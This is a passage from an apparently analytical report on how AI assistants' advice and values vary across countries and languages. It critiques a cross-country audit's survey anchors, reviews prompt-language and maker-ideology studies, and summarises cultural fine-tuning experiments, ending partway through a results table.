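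On some subjects the difference is much larger. Australians and Pakistanis are 0.59 apart on the acceptability of divorce. If the standard deviation in each country were 0.3, a plausible guess, *d* would be about 2 and the overlap about a third. These estimates assume bell curves, which fit badly here because Pakistan's average is so near the bottom of the scale that most answers must bunch together there, but the gap is large by any measure. A regional default about how to bring up divorce would suit far more users than one about, say, choosing a career.

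The gain also depends on where the dividing line falls. If nearly everyone in both countries is on the same side, both countries should have the same default, even if their averages are far apart. For example, people who ask what happened at a protest presumably want to know, whether they live in Lahore or Sydney.

### What people say they want from assistants

All these surveys measure general values, and people may want something different from a machine. A few research teams have asked about assistants directly.

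*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to rate the importance of various qualities in a language model from 0 to 100, before they held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and scored the replies. Participants largely agreed that factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness were important, with average ratings between 86 and 89. They disagreed much more about whether a model's values should align with their own. The average rating was 54, with a standard deviation of 26, so about two-thirds gave scores between 28 and 80. Many people apparently don't mind whether an assistant shares their outlook, as long as it gets things right.

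The models date from 2023, so their ranking hardly matters now. But among U.S. participants, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice out of four. People from different backgrounds also asked many of the same things but disagreed about the replies. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked nearly identical versions of "Does God exist?"

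Each participant also wrote a few sentences on how an AI model should behave, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness came up in 49% of them, and most other values in fewer than a quarter. Even truthfulness meant different things to different people. Some wanted sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. The student in request C could fairly ask for any of these, and a description of the square's architecture would not provide them.

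Some participants asked for guardrails and others rejected them. Many also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do if asked, which supports defaults that users can change. However, the percentages are approximate because two people who sorted the same sample of answers agreed only moderately.

It is doubtful that PRISM could have detected regional preferences at all. All its participants spoke English, and *PLURAL* (2026), which introduces a newer dataset, criticizes PRISM for tilting heavily towards Western countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), by a team at Meta, identifies a less obvious fault, using the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the models offer only secular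 replies, participants will pick the one they like best, and the researchers will not learn that some of them wanted a religious reply.

To get around this, Zhang and colleagues hand-picked model-written replies that expressed different values. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using samples designed to represent each country. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and for each chose among a balanced reply, two replies from opposite ends of a value dimension, and one from Meta's Llama model. In all five countries, most people's choices averaged near the balanced position, but a substantial share fell into each of the four corners of the Inglehart–Welzel map. By contrast, the replies that 21 models wrote in English matched only 41% of people's preferences.

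Some of that spread is probably noise. The average participant made only about seven choices on each dimension, and someone who clicked at random could land in a corner. The requests were also mostly mild, such as travel tips and help with writing, so the choices do not show how Indians or Italians would want an assistant to handle a family quarrel. Still, the result fits the overlap calculation, since every country had participants in every corner of the map.

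Meta then released *Community Alignment*, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons from the same five countries. To collect it, the researchers told a model to write four replies at once "that represent diverse values." In their tests on everyday requests, this instruction raised the share of sets with at least one traditional reply from 15% to 60%. A company can use the same instruction to offer its users in Brazil more family-minded advice and see whether they like it.

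Country may not be the category that people would choose for themselves. For *Cultural Perspectives and Expectations for Generative AI* (van Liemt, Shelby and colleagues, 2026), Google researchers asked 5,629 people in 13 countries which three social identities mattered most when they thought about culture. Overall, 48% named religion or tradition, 39% family and 36% nationality. In Nigeria, 70% named ethnicity or tribe and 27% nationality. Americans were the most likely to name family, at 48%, compared with 18% in both Japan and Indonesia.

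These answers don't establish that Americans are more devoted to their families than the Japanese, because people may leave family out when they take it for granted or think of culture as something larger. The samples were also uneven, and every Nigerian respondent was under 35. But the Nigerian answers suggest that many users there would find the idea of an assistant tuned to "Nigerian values" odd.

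OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested whether the public agrees with the company's *Model Spec*, its rules for how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to requests on sensitive subjects, and GPT-5 Thinking ranked the same replies according to the *Model Spec*. Participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

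An 80% average is only mildly encouraging for a single worldwide standard. About a third of the participants lived in the United States, and all of them could read English, which makes those in Japan or Chile unusual for their countries. The model may also have interpreted the rules in a way that suits popular taste, since its training included data on human preferences. OpenAI acknowledges both problems. It left for later research the disagreements among participants, which matter most for regional variation.

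*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, examines those disagreements more closely. Participants in the same study wrote and rated criteria for a good reply to each request. One request concerned the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. No reply could satisfy all the participants, because some wanted it to stay with economics and leave out religious commentary, while others wanted it to explain the Islamic context or the power men hold over women in such households.

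Hitzig and colleagues used these criteria to predict which new replies people would prefer. The predictions matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of comparisons and individual participants' choices on a little over 60%, where guessing would score 50%.

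## How current models advise users from different countries

Surveys of people's values can't show what an assistant tells those people when they ask for help. Jeripity Venkata tried to measure this in an audit, the source of the arranged match in request A, and reported that three leading models give advice that is more individualist than local values in nearly every country tested. The survey figures used in that comparison have serious faults, but the scores of the models' answers are still informative.

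### An audit of 840 answers

Each of the audit's ten dilemmas ends with "What should I do?", and most set a person's own wishes or judgment against family, community or authority. A student wants to leave a degree that their parents borrowed money to pay for. A woman's husband expects her to give up her career six months after the wedding. An eldest child has a job offer abroad and ageing parents at home. Other users doubt a manager's decision or a doctor's prescription, or have learned that a close relative is harming people outside the family.

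Claude, GPT-5.4 and Gemini gave 30 answers for the United States, all to English prompts that named no country. They gave 810 for nine other countries, where the prompts varied in language and in whether they named the country.

Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek-V3 scored the answers on the audit's scale, where 5 is the most individualist. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted an anchor from each answer's score. The anchor shows how individualist people in the user's country are on the same scale, based on a World Values Survey question meant to fit the dilemma. If an answer about the arranged match scores 4 and the Nigerian anchor is 1, the gap is 3.

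The average gap was 0.76, with 0.92 for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude and 0.46 for Gemini. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan's was −0.43, meaning the advice was more group-minded than the Japanese anchor. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models push Western values on most of the world and treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype. The paper singles out Nigeria and India as having the widest gaps, but its tables imply gaps of about 1.2 for Russia and China and 0.9 for Brazil, all larger than India's.

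### What the survey questions measured

The audit identifies its survey questions by number, so anyone can look them up. The variable list for the seventh wave of the World Values Survey (2023) matches the audit's description of only one of the five:

| Question | What the audit uses it for | What the survey lists | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Attitudes to authority | Confidence in the government | Degree course, manager, doctor |
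| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Woman's career |
| Q45 | Attitudes to divorce | Greater respect for authority, as a future change | Arranged match, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | "Men make better business executives than women do" | Job abroad, reporting a relative |
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion in life | Seeing a therapist, religious event |

The paper is unlikely to have used the right data and merely printed the wrong numbers, because its anchors make little sense as attitudes to divorce and women's work. On the supposed divorce question, Germany scores 2.35 and India 2.39, which would make Germans slightly less accepting of divorce than Indians. On the supposed gender question, Germany (2.09) would be more traditional than Nigeria (2.40). The figures are believable, however, as answers about authority and universities.

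The audit treats distrust of the government as individualism. In 2018, 54% of Mexican respondents had no confidence at all in their government (World Values Survey, 2024). Mexico therefore gets the highest possible anchor in the case of the student who wants to leave the degree course, even though distrust of the government does not show how Mexicans feel about defying their parents.

Jeripity Venkata checked the choice of questions by asking GPT-4o to match each dilemma to one of the same five survey variables, and its matches agreed fairly well with the original ones. But a model can match an arranged marriage to divorce rather than religion even if Q45 isn't about divorce, which it isn't. The survey has more suitable questions. Q185 asks whether divorce is justifiable, Q17 whether obedience is an important quality in a child, and Q27 whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal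 in life.

The anchors also have a problem of scale. According to the audit, each one is a country's average answer, stretched from the survey's scale to a scale of 1 to 5, so that an anchor of 5.00 means the average is at the very top. That could happen only if everyone in the country gave the same extreme answer. In the German data from the World Values Survey, 46% strongly disagreed that men make better executives, 42% disagreed and about 9% agreed. With the four answers numbered from 1 to 4, the average is 3.37, and the audit's formula should give

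1 + 4 × (3.37 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) ≈ 4.2.

The audit reports 5.00 for Mexico's answers about the government, but those answers should give about 4.1. On the same question, it reports 4.10 for American answers, which should give 3.6. For Chinese answers about universities, it reports 1.59 instead of 2.1. The expected figures come from unweighted counts, but weighting could hardly account for differences this large.

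The calculation most likely used the lowest and highest national averages as the ends of the scale. On two of the five questions, the anchors for the audit's ten countries range from exactly 1.00 to 5.00. The other three questions don't fit this pattern, so the calculation may have included additional countries or treated some questions differently. Either way, an anchor of 5.00 means roughly "highest in the group" rather than "as individualist as possible".

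The answers averaged about 3.8 and the anchors about 3.05, a gap of roughly 0.76. This gap is not an absolute distance between advice and opinion, because the anchors come from rescaling national averages between the lowest and the highest country. That tends to put the typical anchor near the middle of the scale, whatever people in those countries believe. If every country in the group became more individualist by the same amount, the anchors would not change.

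The extreme anchors also limit the direction of some gaps. Nigeria's anchor for the arranged match is 1.00, the most collectivist score possible, so any other answer counts as too individualist. Japan's anchor is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, so no answer to those can count as too individualist. Jeripity Venkata tested the Japanese result by leaving out the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, and the negative gap grew slightly. That test still included two of the four dilemmas with an anchor of 5.00.

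So the audit does not establish that models are more individualist than the people they advise, or that the models misjudge Japan, though both could be true. Nigerians may well find the advice too individualist, but measuring confidence in government and universities can't establish that.

### What the scores show without the survey

The answers' scores don't depend on the anchors. The average score was 4.23 for the American baseline, which used English prompts that named no country, and 3.71 for English prompts that named one of the other nine countries. The models appear to give more family-minded advice when the prompt names one of those nine countries.

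However, the instructions to the two scoring models began with the user's country. A model that associates Nigerians with collectivism might give the same answer a lower score when the instructions name Nigeria. Part of the drop from 4.23 to 3.71 could therefore come from the scoring models.

A fairer comparison uses prompts in the local language with and without the country sentence. The judges knew the country in both cases, so only the advising model's information changed:

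| User's country | Local language, country not named | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |

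Naming the country lowered the average by 0.20. The advice became more collectivist for Mexico, China and Nigeria, barely changed for Russia and Germany, and became somewhat more individualist for Brazil.

Nigeria gives the clearest evidence because the audit used English for all its Nigerian prompts, so the version that named no country was identical to the American baseline. The judges gave those answers 4.23 when they believed the user was American and 4.17 when they believed the user was Nigerian, so in this case the user's supposed country hardly affected their scoring. When the prompt included "I am from Nigeria", the score fell to 3.77. A second run of the same prompt scored 3.78, which suggests that the drop was not random noise. However, each score averages only 30 answers, and the judges may have been less even-handed about other countries.

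It's also unclear whether the answers changed only in tone, which few people would object to, or in the advice itself. A model that mentions the importance of family in Nigeria and then gives the same recommendation might get a lower score than one that leaves the remark out. The two judges often disagreed about individual answers (their scores had a correlation of 0.575), and no human readers checked the scores.

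The scores also differ by subject. The audit reports a gap for each dilemma, and adding the anchors back gives an approximate score. The answers averaged about 4.3 on the woman's career and 4.2 on the arranged match, but only 3.1 on challenging the manager. Most users in the position of the woman in request A would therefore have got advice that clearly favoured their own choice, while a worker who objected to a superior's plan would have got advice near the middle of the scale. Jeripity Venkata suggests that the models learned caution about managers from professional advice, which usually favours working within the hierarchy. Caution may also be sensible in this case, since the user had said that open objections could damage a career.

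DeepSeek-V3 also scored how much each answer stressed personal autonomy. Gemini averaged about 4.4 out of 5 and the other two models about 4.6. Such high scores would be unlikely if the models simply deferred to a user's culture. They are consistent with an assistant that acknowledges the family's feelings at length but still tells the user that the decision is theirs. The score of 2.77 that DeepSeek-V3 gave for family orientation is harder to interpret. The audit presents it as a sign that models play down family duty, but the only scale in DeepSeek-V3's instructions ran from collectivist at 1 to individualist at 5, and on that scale 2.77 leans slightly towards the family.

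India stands out in the table. Even without the country sentence, answers in Hindi averaged 3.15, while no other language averaged below 3.90. Writing in Hindi suggests that a user is probably Indian, but Korean and Japanese also hint at a user's country, and their effects were much smaller. Machine translation may have made the Hindi dilemmas more deferential than the English ones. Translation can't explain everything, though, because English answers to users who said they were Indian scored just as low. The audit did not include Pakistan, so applying the Indian figures to a woman in Lahore would be a guess.

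### Chinese and English prompts

The best-known study of prompt language is *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (2025), by Lu, Song and Zhang, management researchers at MIT and Tsinghua University. They gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT and to ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. They ran each test 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese.

MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes some tests of how far two models' answers put the group ahead of the individual. The models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pairs of circles that stood for a person and a relative or colleague, where more overlap meant a closer bond. Both models gave more group-minded ratings and chose circles with more overlap in Chinese.

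Other tests concerned styles of reasoning. *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (Dolan, 2026) describes one in which the models read that all things made of plants are healthy and that cigarettes are made of plants, then had to say whether it follows that cigarettes are healthy. The conclusion is false, but it does follow logically. The models accepted the logic more often in English and rejected it on intuition more often in Chinese.

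In the test closest to an ordinary request, the researchers asked GPT to help choose an insurance slogan. It was more likely to recommend "Your future, your peace of mind" when asked in English and "Your family's future, your promise" when asked in Chinese. When the researchers wrote in English but told the model that it was an average person born and living in China, its answers were close to those it gave in Chinese.

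Within months, two linguists disputed the general conclusion in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (Sun and Wang, 2025). They pointed out that Lu and colleagues had tested only two models, with between 4 and 12 items per task. Running the same few items a hundred times gives a precise estimate for those items but little evidence of how the model would respond to others. Sun and Wang wrote 30 to 60 items for each of four new experiments and tested eight newer models on them, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5.

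They found no overall effect of language on any of the four tasks, but it did affect some models' answers. It affected DeepSeek and Qwen on the first task; GPT, ERNIE and Qwen on explaining people's behaviour; and GPT and Kimi on predicting how relationships would develop. It affected no model on logic puzzles. *Nature Human Behaviour*, which had published the original study, rejected the critique, saying it did not fundamentally challenge the study's conclusions.

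Sun and Wang's experiments are not a clean replication of Lu and colleagues' work. Lu and colleagues had not released their items, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones from the published psychological scales. They also made the models give reasons, which may have changed the answers. In the task about explaining behaviour, they told the models to respond as an average Chinese person in both the English and Chinese prompts. Lu and colleagues had found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones, so it could have hidden the difference Sun and Wang were looking for.

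The critique still casts doubt on whether Chinese prompts reliably make assistants more group-minded. GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5, models from 2023 and 2024, probably did shift on the original items, but the newer models did not shift consistently. This fits Jeripity Venkata's audit, in which prompts in the local language moved Claude and Gemini in opposite directions.

### Whether models favour their home country

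Two studies seem to disagree about whether a model's values come from its maker. If they do, a company in Jakarta could choose between an American and a Chinese assistant based on their values.

In *The American Ghost in the Machine*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave eight models a 24-question survey that the psychologist Geert Hofstede and a colleague had designed to compare national cultures. The answers produce scores on six dimensions, including individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The researchers measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the differences between their scores on each dimension.

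When the prompt named no country, five of the eight models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek V3.1, a Chinese model, was the closest, with a total distance of 52 points over the six dimensions, compared with 87 for GPT-5. DeepSeek's two models were further from China than from any of the other five countries. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4, both American, were closest to Iran, and France's Mistral Large wasn't close to any of the six countries in the study. Luther and Brown conclude that a model's training data matters more than where its maker is based.

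Telling the models to answer as people from a particular country reduced the total distance for seven of the eight. But every model told to answer as a French person ended up closer to the United States than to France. A company that relies on a line in the system prompt to produce local values should therefore check that it works.

The distances depend partly on constants that the researcher chooses for Hofstede's formulas. Luther and Brown set theirs to put the middle of the scores at 50. Different constants would move every model closer to some countries and further from others. Many of the questions concern jobs and bosses, so the closeness to Iran may mean little for advice about a marriage.

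Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, used models' descriptions of people instead of questionnaires. They asked 19 models, in up to six languages, to tell them about each of 3,991 politically prominent people, from heads of government to activists. In a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". The first request resembles a student's question when looking someone up, and it doesn't reveal that anyone is testing the model's opinions.

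The ratings varied with the prompt's language and the region where the model was made. American models answering in English rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists much more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models gave higher ratings to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Models from Western countries tended to favour people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while models from Arab countries rated them less favourably.

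Models from the same country also differed clearly, so a model's country of origin is only a rough guide even to its politics. Google's Gemini was more favourable to progressive figures, while Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, was more favourable to figures associated with national sovereignty and central authority. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen leaned towards environmental causes and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's model leaned towards central planning. Buyl and colleagues think Baidu was aiming at the domestic market and Alibaba at an international one.

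Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of the differences may come from how it rates text rather than from what it wrote. Buyl and colleagues did not try to find the causes. The effect of the maker's region remained when they averaged across languages, so text in the local language probably isn't the whole explanation. Companies also choose which documents to train on and which answers to reward. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says in Dolan's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (2026) that the effects may be small in isolation but substantial given how widely people will use these models.

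The two studies are easier to reconcile if we consider their subjects separately. A government that regulates AI companies has strong reasons to care how a model describes its leaders and critics, but little reason to care whether the model values job security. A Chinese company could therefore train its model on much the same international text as other companies and still adjust what it says about politics. The model's answers about work would then look American, while its answers about dissidents would look Chinese. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the studies used different versions of DeepSeek and neither examined how the training was done.

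The choice of assistant seems to matter more for the student in request C than for the woman in request A. The student asks about the kind of politics on which Chinese and American models differ. On family matters, there is little sign that a model from a more family-minded country gives more family-minded advice.

### Why matching local opinion does not make advice good

Even if a corrected audit, with the right survey questions and a fixed scale, found that an assistant had no gap in any country, the assistant might still give terrible advice.

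In one of the ten dilemmas, a person has had severe anxiety and low mood for almost a year. A doctor recommends a therapist, but the family says seeing one would bring shame. The Nigerian anchor for this dilemma is 1.09, because most Nigerians say religion is very important to them. To match it, an assistant would have to give nearly the most collectivist answer possible, which would presumably mean telling the user to respect the family's wishes and not go. Many devout Nigerians would be appalled by that advice. In the dilemma about the relative who is harming outsiders, matching Nigeria's anchor of 1.61 would probably mean advising the user to stay silent.

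Better survey data would not solve this problem, because a community's prevailing attitude may keep a person from getting help. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, Jia, Lam and Wang (2026) gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 a message from a friend who could not concentrate and had no energy, and asked each model to rate from 0 to 100 how likely it would be to recommend a therapist. GPT-4o's average rating was 81 when the message was in English and 72 when it was in Chinese. DeepSeek-V3's was 70 in English and 46 in Chinese.

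The setting also affected DeepSeek's scores. Its averages imply a score of about 73 for an English message set in the United States and 36 for a Chinese message set in China, though the friend's symptoms were the same in both. Jia and colleagues told the models to answer as people from each background would, so the lower score may accurately reflect attitudes in China, where many people avoid treatment to protect their reputation. An audit that rewarded cultural alignment would count that as a success, even though a friend with depression needs the same treatment in either language. The study used only one short message and measured responses on a scale, so its results may not match what the models would say in a conversation.

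An assistant can also match an average while suiting few people. Among Americans in the World Values Survey, 33% call religion very important and 20% not at all important, so moderately religious advice for everyone would come close to the average and suit neither group. Opposite mistakes could also cancel out. If the local average were 3, an assistant that told half its users to obey their parents and the other half to cut them off would match it perfectly.

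A benchmark with one anchor per country would also treat adapting advice to a user's circumstances as an error. For example, an assistant might be more cautious with a woman in Lagos who would be homeless if her parents threw her out than with one who has her own flat.

A large and reliable gap would still be worth investigating. If assistants kept giving Nigerians much more individualist advice than Nigerians give one another, the assistants might be overlooking things that most people in Lagos know, such as which aunt can change a father's mind or how long a family remembers a public refusal. Researchers could show the answers to Nigerians who have faced an arranged match, without revealing which country each answer was meant for, and ask what the answers got wrong. They would need to include both women who refused the match and women who accepted it.

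## What experiments on cultural fine-tuning found

If an assistant's advice seems foreign to users in one country, the company that makes it could try to train it on local values. Researchers have tried this with small models, mostly using answers from the World Values Survey. The trained models usually came closer to the survey answers, but they also got worse at other things, some of which matter a lot to people who disagree with their neighbours.

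### How a model learns from survey answers

A typical training example describes a real respondent, such as a 34-year-old married woman from Lagos who finished secondary school and considers herself working class, then gives a survey question, its numbered answers and the number she chose. The model predicts a number, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make her actual answer more probable. After thousands of examples, the researchers give the model descriptions of people who were not in the training data and check its predictions.

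Such an example trains the model to answer as the woman would. It doesn't show the model what to say if she asks for help, so any change in the model's advice is a side effect.

Researchers also have to decide which answers to train on. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, used individual respondents' answers. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, used only the most common answer in each demographic group, which removed all disagreement within each group before training.

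### Matching the majority

Zhang and colleagues trained six open models with 4 to 9 billion weights each. The training data came from 20 people in each of 14 countries, including Nigeria, Tajikistan, Uruguay and New Zealand, and the test data from 80 other people per country. The 31 questions covered subjects such as trust in foreigners, attendance at religious services and signing petitions, but not marriage or obedience to parents.

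The scores depend on the similarity *S* of two answers, *a* and *b*. If a question has *n* answers in a natural order, then

*S*(*a*, *b*) = 1 − |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*n* − 1),

so two neighbouring answers on a four-point scale have a similarity of 0.67. If the answers have no order, *S* is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they differ. Multiplied by 100, the two scores are:

alignment = average of *S*(model's answer for a person, that person's own answer)

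diversity = average of 1 − *S*(model's answer for one person, model's answer for someone from another country)

Training raised alignment in all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points, but made their answers less diverse. Diversity scores were between 17.5 and 31.2 before training and below 11 afterward, compared with 37.9 for the real respondents. In the most extreme case, a version of Gemma gained about two points of alignment, but its diversity fell to 0.5, meaning it gave people in 14 countries practically the same answers.

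A model can raise its alignment score by ignoring minority views. Suppose again that 70% of people put family first and 30% put personal choice first, and that nothing in their descriptions shows who holds which view. A model that reproduced this split at random would match a given person's answer with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If it answered "family" for everyone, it would match 70% of people and score 12 points higher, but it would portray a country where nobody puts personal choice first.

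The trained models chose the most common human answer 46% to 58% of the time, up from about 40%. People used an average of 3.6 different options per question, while the untrained models used 2.1 to 2.7 and the trained models used 1.1 to 1.7.

The diversity score compares only people from different countries, so a model could give one answer for all Nigerians and the opposite answer for all Australians without lowering its score. The low scores therefore show that the trained models hardly distinguished one country from another, even though a company would do this kind of training to make its assistant differ by country.

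Some of the flattening may come from the test itself, because Zhang and colleagues used a setting that makes a model always give its most likely answer. Under that setting, a model that had learned the 70–30 split perfectly would still answer "family" every time. The untrained models varied more under the same setting, so training did make the most likely answer depend less on the person. But repeated sampling might have shown more variety.

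Majority matching also can't explain every result. About 54% of respondents said they trusted people of another nationality "somewhat", yet nearly all the trained models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models gave this answer because it is close to most people's views, but "somewhat" would score highest on their own formula because more than half of respondents chose it. A likelier cause is the training sample, which the researchers selected for varied answers and may have had a different majority.

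The effect on minorities within a country was mixed. Zhang and colleagues looked at the Nigerians whom the models represented worst. After training on answers from all 14 countries, alignment with this group rose in three models and fell in three, most sharply in Qwen2.5, from 51.5 to 37.6. When the researchers left out the American and Australian answers, alignment fell in all six models. This drop is hard to explain because Nigerians made up a larger share of the remaining data.

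Zhang and colleagues think the loss of diversity may be built into how neural networks learn. Their low-rank hypothesis is that training favours simple solutions that change a model in only a few independent ways, so strong signals such as majority views crowd out weaker ones. As evidence, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons most active before training remained so afterwards, and the newly active set was usually less than half the size of the old one.

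This fits the hypothesis, but a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer would probably use fewer neurons whatever the cause. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis does not prove a cause. The answers may be alike simply because the descriptions contain too little information. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite an earlier finding that details such as age, gender and education explain less than 10% of the variation in people's responses on most subjective tasks. If a Nigerian's age and marital status reveal little about her opinions, the best guess for almost any Nigerian is the majority's answer. An assistant with this problem would do better if it knew more about each user, whereas a low-rank limit might remain however much it knew.

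### Errors that moved from one group to another

Czolgowski and Iyasele examined who gains and who loses when a company trains a model to serve particular groups better. They tested models on one question, "How important is God in your life?", answered on a scale from 1 to 10. They divided respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education, and asked each model to answer 100 times as a member of each group.

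Their measure of error is the Wasserstein distance, which shows how far one would have to move the model's answers along the scale to reproduce the people's answers. If *F*(*k*) is the share of answers at or below *k*, then

error = (1/9) × the sum, for *k* from 1 to 9, of |*F*(*k*) for people − *F*(*k*) for the model|.

An error of 0 means the model's answers have the same distribution as people's, and 1 means that all the people are at one end of the scale and all the model's answers are at the other. Unlike the alignment score, this measure penalizes a model for always giving the majority's answer when people disagree.

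Bielik, a Polish model, was least accurate for five American groups, three of them aged 18 to 29. For example, 37% of American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education answered 10 to the question about God, while Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. Czolgowski and Iyasele trained a LoRA add-on in less than 14 minutes on the five groups' answers to 236 questions unrelated to religion. Bielik's error on the question about God then fell for all five groups, by an average of 16.8%, so the add-on had evidently learned something about these Americans that applied to a new subject.

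The other 58 groups seemed unharmed at first. Their average error rose by only 0.019, which was not statistically significant. Dividing the groups by country gives a very different result:

| Country | Groups | Average change in error | Groups served better | Groups served worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 23 | +0.077 | 3 | 20 |
| Slovakia | 23 | −0.032 | 20 | 3 |
| United States, groups not used in training | 12 | +0.008 | 6 | 6 |

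The overall test asked only whether the average change differed from zero, and the Slovak improvement cancelled much of the Chinese decline:

(23 × 0.077 − 23 × 0.032 + 12 × 0.008) ÷ 58 ≈ 0.02.

Error rose by an average of 50% for the Chinese groups. The training had made Bielik's answers more religious for everyone, which suited Slovaks, whose answers resemble Americans', but not Chinese respondents, about half of whom answered 1. The five worst-served groups were now all Chinese people aged 50 or over. The worst of these had an error of 0.439, compared with 0.365 for the worst-served American group before training.

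The same method failed on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model that was least accurate about older Chinese men. Training on their answers increased its error for four of the five target groups, because the model rated God as even more important than before. Czolgowski and Iyasele suspect two causes, the model's small size and earlier training that may have rewarded respectful answers about religion, but they tested neither.

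Results from one question and three countries can't show how often errors move in this way, but they do show that a company needs to check every group separately, including groups in countries it never meant to affect.

### Separate training for each culture

Giving each country its own add-on might prevent such spillover. In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained separate LoRA add-ons for ten cultures, defined by language and region, and tested how well each one identified offensive posts from all ten. If the training had taught local norms, each add-on should have done best on posts from its own culture.

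With survey data alone, only two of the ten add-ons for Llama, the Chinese and the Spanish, scored highest on posts in their own language. The Spanish add-on, trained on answers from Argentina and Mexico, also scored highest on Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Greek, Portuguese and Turkish posts. On Arabic posts, the Arabic add-on's score was only 42% of the Spanish add-on's.

To measure how distinct the add-ons were, Adilazuarda and colleagues divided each add-on's score on its own culture by the best score any add-on achieved there, then averaged the ten ratios. The average was 0.76, where 1 would mean that every add-on was the best one for its own culture.

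The models seem to have learned the answer format better than they learned the cultures. Training on survey answers cut Llama's unusable replies from 21% to 11% but did not improve its overall score for spotting offensive posts. One add-on trained on all ten cultures averaged 34.6 on that test, while ten add-ons trained on one culture each averaged 28.0.

Adilazuarda and colleagues then added NormAd, a collection of social norms illustrated by short stories, and Wikipedia articles about each culture. In one NormAd story, a guest in the United Kingdom texts before visiting a friend and asks when she should leave. Adding NormAd to the survey data raised Llama's distinctness from 0.76 to 0.89 and its score on offensive posts from 29.6 to 40.9. Perhaps stories work better because they show how people apply a custom, while a survey answer gives only a number. But Gemma's and Qwen's scores on offensive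 posts hardly changed, so stories may not help every model.

The researchers also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in subjects such as mathematics and biology, to check whether training on values had damaged their factual knowledge. Llama's score fell from 45.4 to 42.8 after training on survey answers, although the paper's text describes this as an improvement. With survey answers, Wikipedia and NormAd together, it rose to 52.6. Gemma's score rose from 45.3 with survey answers alone to 64.9 with all three. But using all three left Llama's add-ons no more distinct than survey answers alone did, and made Gemma's less distinct.

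Some of the exam scores may greatly understate the models' knowledge. After training on NormAd alone, Llama scored 19.6 and Gemma 8.1, but 72% of Llama's replies and 83% of Gemma's were not in the required form, and the scoring program counted every such reply as an "A". Survey training produced no unusable exam replies, so the smaller drop that followed it needs another explanation, and chance may be part of it. Scores for a less polished version of Llama ranged from 20 with the Turkish add-on to 49 with the Bengali one, and there is no obvious reason why training on Turkish opinions would do more harm to a model's knowledge of chemistry.

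### False customs and genuine requests

The experiments described so far asked models to choose from fixed answers or label posts. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked models for advice in free text, which is closer to ordinary use. They used the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to customs, to create 9,261 everyday situations in 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the model has to say what the host should do. According to the Atlas, the host should put it aside and open it later. Two other models judged whether each answer fitted the documented custom.

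In some prompts, the researchers added a false statement, such as "Gifts are opened immediately upon receiving", to see whether the model would still give the right advice. In others, someone in the story made a genuine but unusual request. For example, a host might ask a guest to keep their shoes on where people normally take them off, and a considerate guest would keep them on.

Arif and colleagues trained LoRA add-ons on model-written answers that followed the customs of 67 countries. They then trained a second set with additional examples, including some in which the answer corrects a false statement. The table gives the percentage of good answers:

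| Model | Training | Follows the custom when told only the country | Follows the custom despite a false statement | Does what a person asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 58.6 | 17.3 | 74.9 |
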